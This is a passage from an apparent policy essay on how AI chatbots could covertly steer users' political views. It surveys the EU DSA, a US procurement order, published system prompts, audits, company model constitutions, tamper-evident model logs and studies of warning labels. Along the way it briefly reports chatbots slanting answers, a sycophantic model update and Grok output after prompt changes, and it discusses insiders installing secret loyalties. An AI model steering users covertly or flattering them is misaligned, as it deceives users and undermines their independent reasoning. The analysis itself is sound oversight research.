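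Articles 34 and 35 go further by requiring the largest services to assess each year how their design contributes to certain risks and to take reasonable steps to reduce them. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines for providers of Very Large Online Platforms* (2024) quote one of these risks as "any actual or foreseeable negative effects on civic discourse and electoral processes". A slanted feed could fit this description even if no individual user suffered noticeable harm.

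The results so far are disappointing. *From First to Second Iteration*, by the advocacy groups Liberties and EPD, examined the platforms' second set of risk reports, published in November 2025, and found no substantive progress since the first set in how the platforms dealt with civic discourse and elections. DSA Observatory's *How has the DSA performed in protecting election integrity?* calls the record in recent Romanian, German and Polish elections sobering, and stresses that the system relies on platforms assessing themselves. National regulators and the Commission publish an annual overview of the risks, but *Identifying and assessing systemic risks and mitigation measures* (2026) argues that the first one mostly compiled information, with little analysis.

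In December 2025 the Commission issued its first fine under the DSA, fining X €120 million for misleading blue check marks, a poor advertising archive and barriers to researchers who wanted data. In January 2026 it extended a separate investigation of X's recommender system, and in February it provisionally found that TikTok's design, including its recommender, was addictive. The X decision's findings on researchers' access may matter most for steering, because outsiders can't measure a slant in a feed without data.

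The DSA fits chatbots badly because most of them neither spread users' posts nor work quite like a search engine. In late 2025 OpenAI reported about 120 million monthly European users of ChatGPT's search feature, and the Commission began considering whether to treat it as a very large search engine. Doing so would bring ChatGPT's search answers under Articles 34, 35 and 38, but OpenAI would still be exempt, as a search provider, from explaining its main parameters under Article 27.

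### The US order against "woke AI"

In July 2025 President Trump signed an order, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", that tells federal agencies to buy only language models that meet two principles. The first is that a model should answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty. The second, ideological neutrality, bars developers from intentionally building partisan judgements into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. A vendor that breaks the contract may have to pay for its model's removal.

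Under the second principle, a company selling to the government could instruct its model to argue against Measure C only if it did so openly. The order lets vendors demonstrate compliance by disclosing a model's system prompt, specifications or test results. A republican could support this part, since it targets hidden steering regardless of the politics behind it.

The rest of the order is less even-handed. It presents diversity, equity and inclusion as its leading example of ideological dogma, and objects to concepts such as systemic racism and unconscious bias. Officials who serve the president judge whether a vendor has complied. A company that wants federal contracts therefore has a reason to adjust its model to match what it guesses those officials would consider neutral. It might make the same change to its public version, because maintaining two versions costs money.

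Critics object that neutrality rules give the state the steering power they are supposed to remove. The objection is strong when officials have to judge what a model says. The dispute over The Washington Post's test of six models showed that a one-sided answer may be biased or may just reflect the scientific consensus. Whoever enforces a neutrality rule has to decide which.

The order's defenders can answer that it covers only what the government buys, and any customer may choose a product. American law also makes it hard for the government to regulate much beyond its own purchases. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court said that a state can't interfere with private speech to advance its own idea of ideological balance. That case was about social media feeds, and courts haven't settled whether a chatbot's answers are its owner's speech.

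A government can pressure companies without a general law, as Missouri's attorney general did when he sent letters about how chatbots ranked presidents. In February 2026 the Trump administration told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models after the company refused to drop its limits on mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. A government could apply the same pressure over chatbots' political answers, though that dispute wasn't about them.

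The objection is much weaker against rules about procedure. A duty to publish system prompts applies equally to a prompt that favours tenants and one that favours landlords, so officials can enforce it without taking a side on rent control. The DSA falls somewhere in between. EU regulators have responded to accusations of censorship by stressing that the law involves no rulings on individual posts, according to Tech Policy Press' *Assessing What an EU Report Says About Systemic Risks*. But the Commission still decides whether a platform has done enough to protect "civic discourse", and a less scrupulous Commission could use that judgement to favour its allies. Having independent regulators make these decisions and courts review them would reduce the risk but not remove it.

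### Prompts, change logs, audits and separation of duties

Procedural rules work only if someone can find out what a company did. Four kinds of inspection and control could help, but each has different gaps.

| Safeguard | A line added to the prompt | A slant added in training | An employee acting alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published prompts | Readable, if the company publishes every prompt in use | Invisible | Readable afterwards |
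| Change log | Dated | Shows that the model changed, but not how its answers did | Missing, if the employee can bypass the log |
| External audit | Easy to find with access to the prompt | Harder to find, especially without the training data | May reveal weak internal controls |
| Separation of duties | Requires a colleague's approval | Requires several colleagues' cooperation | Prevents most attempts |

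Anthropic publishes dated versions of the system prompts for its Claude apps, and xAI began publishing Grok's in May 2025. Both do so voluntarily, and the published prompts may not include every prompt in use, as with Grok's character prompts. After the sycophantic update to ChatGPT in 2025, OpenAI promised to announce even subtle changes to its models. Monitors could use a log of such changes to choose which dates to compare, but the voter would learn almost nothing from an entry such as "improved responses on civic topics".

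Banks have long separated duties so that the person who requests a payment can't also approve it. After the "white genocide" incident, xAI said that employees could no longer change Grok's prompt without review and that a team would monitor its answers around the clock. Two months later, Grok was praising Hitler after a change the company itself had made. Internal controls can stop a rogue employee, but they do much less to restrain the people in charge. If three independent reviewers would each approve an improper change one time in ten, all three would approve it one time in a thousand, but reviewers aren't independent if the same chief executive can fire them all.

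The DSA requires the largest platforms to pay for an independent audit every year. An auditor who depends on a company for repeat business has some reason to be lenient, a familiar problem in accounting. The EU's code of practice also calls for developers of the most capable models to use outside evaluators in many cases.

American state laws require less. Since January 2026, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act has required large AI developers to publish a safety framework, report serious incidents and protect certain whistleblowers. The framework must describe how the company secures unreleased models against unauthorised changes, including by insiders, which could make it harder for one employee to install a secret loyalty. But companies don't have to use outside evaluators; they must only disclose whether they did. The act focuses on catastrophes, such as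 incidents that cause more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in damage, so it wouldn't require a company to report a slant about Measure C, and probably wouldn't protect an engineer who exposed one. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, has a similar focus.

A second California law requires developers to publish a general summary of their training data. A summary might show that a model was trained on news articles and public forums, but not whether those sources mostly opposed rent control.

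### What the companies promise

Some companies have also written down how their models should treat users. Under Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, the model should protect users' ability to reason for themselves. Claude should offer balanced perspectives where relevant, be wary of promoting its own views, and encourage independent thinking over reliance on Claude. It may influence beliefs with evidence and sound arguments, but not with techniques that exploit psychological weaknesses, and it shouldn't pursue hidden agendas. One test in the constitution, much like Christman's, is whether the person would be upset to learn how Claude had tried to influence her.

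The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec tell its models not to steer users in pursuit of an agenda of their own. The Spec counts selective emphasis and leaving out relevant facts as steering, so it covers the missing exemption more clearly than Article 5(1)(a) does. It also forbids models to pursue revenue for OpenAI as a goal in itself. In the Spec, OpenAI says it won't allow anyone to use its models for large-scale manipulation or to erode participation in civic life. It also promises further transparency when it significantly changes its models' behaviour through system messages or because of local laws.

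Both documents allow operators to customise a model. A landlords' association or a tenants' advocacy group could openly run a chatbot that argues for its side. The promises protect users best on the companies' own general-purpose apps.

Anthropic's constitution deals more directly with concentrated power. It compares Claude to the soldiers and officials whose cooperation coups have always needed, and asks it to refuse to help anyone seize power illegitimately, even if the request comes from Anthropic. Its listed signs of illegitimacy include fraud, secrecy, and evading the checks of courts and elections. This responds directly to the argument of *AI-Enabled Coups*. The Model Spec says less about concentrated power, although OpenAI's 2018 charter promises to avoid uses of AI that unduly concentrate it.

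These promises are also limited in scope. Anthropic says that its constitution covers its general-access Claude models, and that some specialised models don't fully fit it. The promises therefore offer less assurance about systems that a company keeps for itself, the kind that worried Stix and colleagues.

### What binds a developer who can retrain the model

A model that refuses an improper order protects users only until its developer replaces it with one that obeys. Under Anthropic's constitution, Claude may refuse to take part in something it considers wrong, but it shouldn't lie to Anthropic, sabotage its work or resist retraining. This rule is sensible because a model that could block its own correction might also block the correction of its mistakes. But it means that the final protection against Anthropic has to come from people and institutions rather than from Claude. Anthropic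 says it has internal mechanisms to stop its official processes from misusing Claude, but outsiders can't easily check how well these mechanisms work.

Developers can also rewrite their promises. In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from the risk categories it formally tests for under its Preparedness Framework. It said it would handle the risk through the Model Spec, restrictions on political campaigning and investigations of misuse. That may be a sensible division of work, but OpenAI's users had no say in the decision.

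A published promise still has some force. Employees can compare it with what their managers ask for, and journalists can test whether the model behaves as promised. In the United States, consumer protection law forbids companies to deceive customers about their products, so a regulator could act against a company that advertised a model with no hidden agenda and then secretly gave it one. Precise promises are easier to enforce because there is less room to dispute whether the company kept them. For example, a promise to publish every system prompt within a day is easier to check than a promise that a chatbot will respect users' reasoning.

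To make secret changes harder, a company could compute a fingerprint of each model and prompt, a short code that changes if anyone alters the files, and add it to a public log that nobody can edit. An auditor who had examined one version would then know when the company replaced it, without the company having to publish the files. Users would also need proof that the server answering them runs the version in the log. Apple does something similar for its cloud AI service. It publishes fingerprints of the server software and designs iPhones to send data only to servers whose software is listed. No leading chatbot company seems to offer this for its models' parameters and prompts.

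Such a log would prevent a company from showing auditors one model and giving voters another. It wouldn't show whether a new version was slanted, so auditors would have to examine each one. If independent auditors had access to the training data, and a regulator could act on what they found, the company could no longer count on steering people with impunity. This combination comes closer than any promise to limiting the company's power.

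### Warning users

Laws and audits take years, but a company, school or newspaper could warn users almost immediately. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Reed Orchinik and David Rand tested a short warning on 3,208 Americans between January and September 2026. The warning was that language models aren't always accurate or balanced, that people can prompt them to persuade or manipulate, and that the models may emphasise one side of an issue.

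In the first experiment, 1,992 people discussed housing and zoning with GPT-4.1. In the second, 1,216 people discussed one of 15 political questions with Grok 4.5. Some participants in each experiment saw the warning before a conversation of at least three exchanges in which the model tried to change their minds. Across both experiments, the warning reduced the change in people's views by 48.1% (95% confidence interval: 36.8% to 59.5%), or about 2 points on average on a scale from 0 to 100.

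Some people in the second experiment also learned which side the model would argue for, but this more specific warning worked no better than the general one. That is encouraging because outsiders will seldom know which way a particular chatbot leans. The warnings had no significant effect on people's trust in AI overall. The paper hasn't yet been peer reviewed, and it doesn't show how long the protection lasts.

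Warnings can also make good arguments less persuasive. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026), ChatGPT tried to correct misconceptions, including an exaggerated belief in the benefits of rent control. It had instructions to stay truthful and argue for the view most academic economists accept. The strongest warning that ChatGPT was biased against the participant's party made it 28% less persuasive. That warning included a photograph of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, with Donald Trump or Nancy Pelosi, depending on the participant's party.

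A milder warning without the photograph reduced persuasion by 23%. The share of people who completely abandoned their misconception fell from 34.4% without a warning to 22.1% with the strongest one. People who saw the strongest warning also trusted chatbots slightly less in general and were less willing to use AI to challenge their opinions again.

A politician could use this effect to protect supporters from accurate corrections by telling them that every chatbot is biased against them. Orchinik and Rand's general warning seems safer because it doesn't accuse a particular side. But they tested it on political questions where both sides have reasonable arguments, so they don't know whether the warning would also make people resist the truth about a conspiracy theory.

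### Why warnings may fail against unnoticed influence

Warnings of this kind probably work by helping people recognise an attempt to persuade them. In both studies, the model argued openly about a subject people had just given an opinion on. Someone who knows an argument is coming can look for weaknesses in it. A chatbot that just leaves out an exemption gives people no argument to resist, and the same may be true of the writing assistants that swayed people despite warnings.

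Orchinik and Rand also had the models argue against participants' existing views, except when those views were near the middle of the scale. The experiments therefore don't show whether a warning would help against a slant that matches what people already believe, the kind they seldom notice.

Participants read the warning just before a single conversation, whereas regular users would see it every day and might soon ignore it. If they did keep paying attention, a permanent label would make them more sceptical of honest answers too. For example, if one reply in a hundred were slanted, a label on every reply would also cast doubt on the 99 honest ones.

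The company would usually control the label as well. European transparency rules require companies to make clear that people are talking to an AI system, but they don't require companies to disclose that the system's owner has told it to favour one side. A company that wanted to steer its users secretly would have no reason to add this to the label.

A more useful warning would give people something to do. The chatbot could link to the official text of Measure C and offer the best argument its answer left out, or a newspaper could publish a list of known omissions. Marchal and colleagues also propose "knowledge sanctuaries" to protect people's resilience as they come to rely on AI. Researchers could test the simpler ideas by warning some people and, a month later, giving everyone in the study a chatbot that omits the exemption and never argues for either side. If the people who were warned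 were no more likely than the rest to discover the exemption, the warning didn't protect them from this kind of steering.
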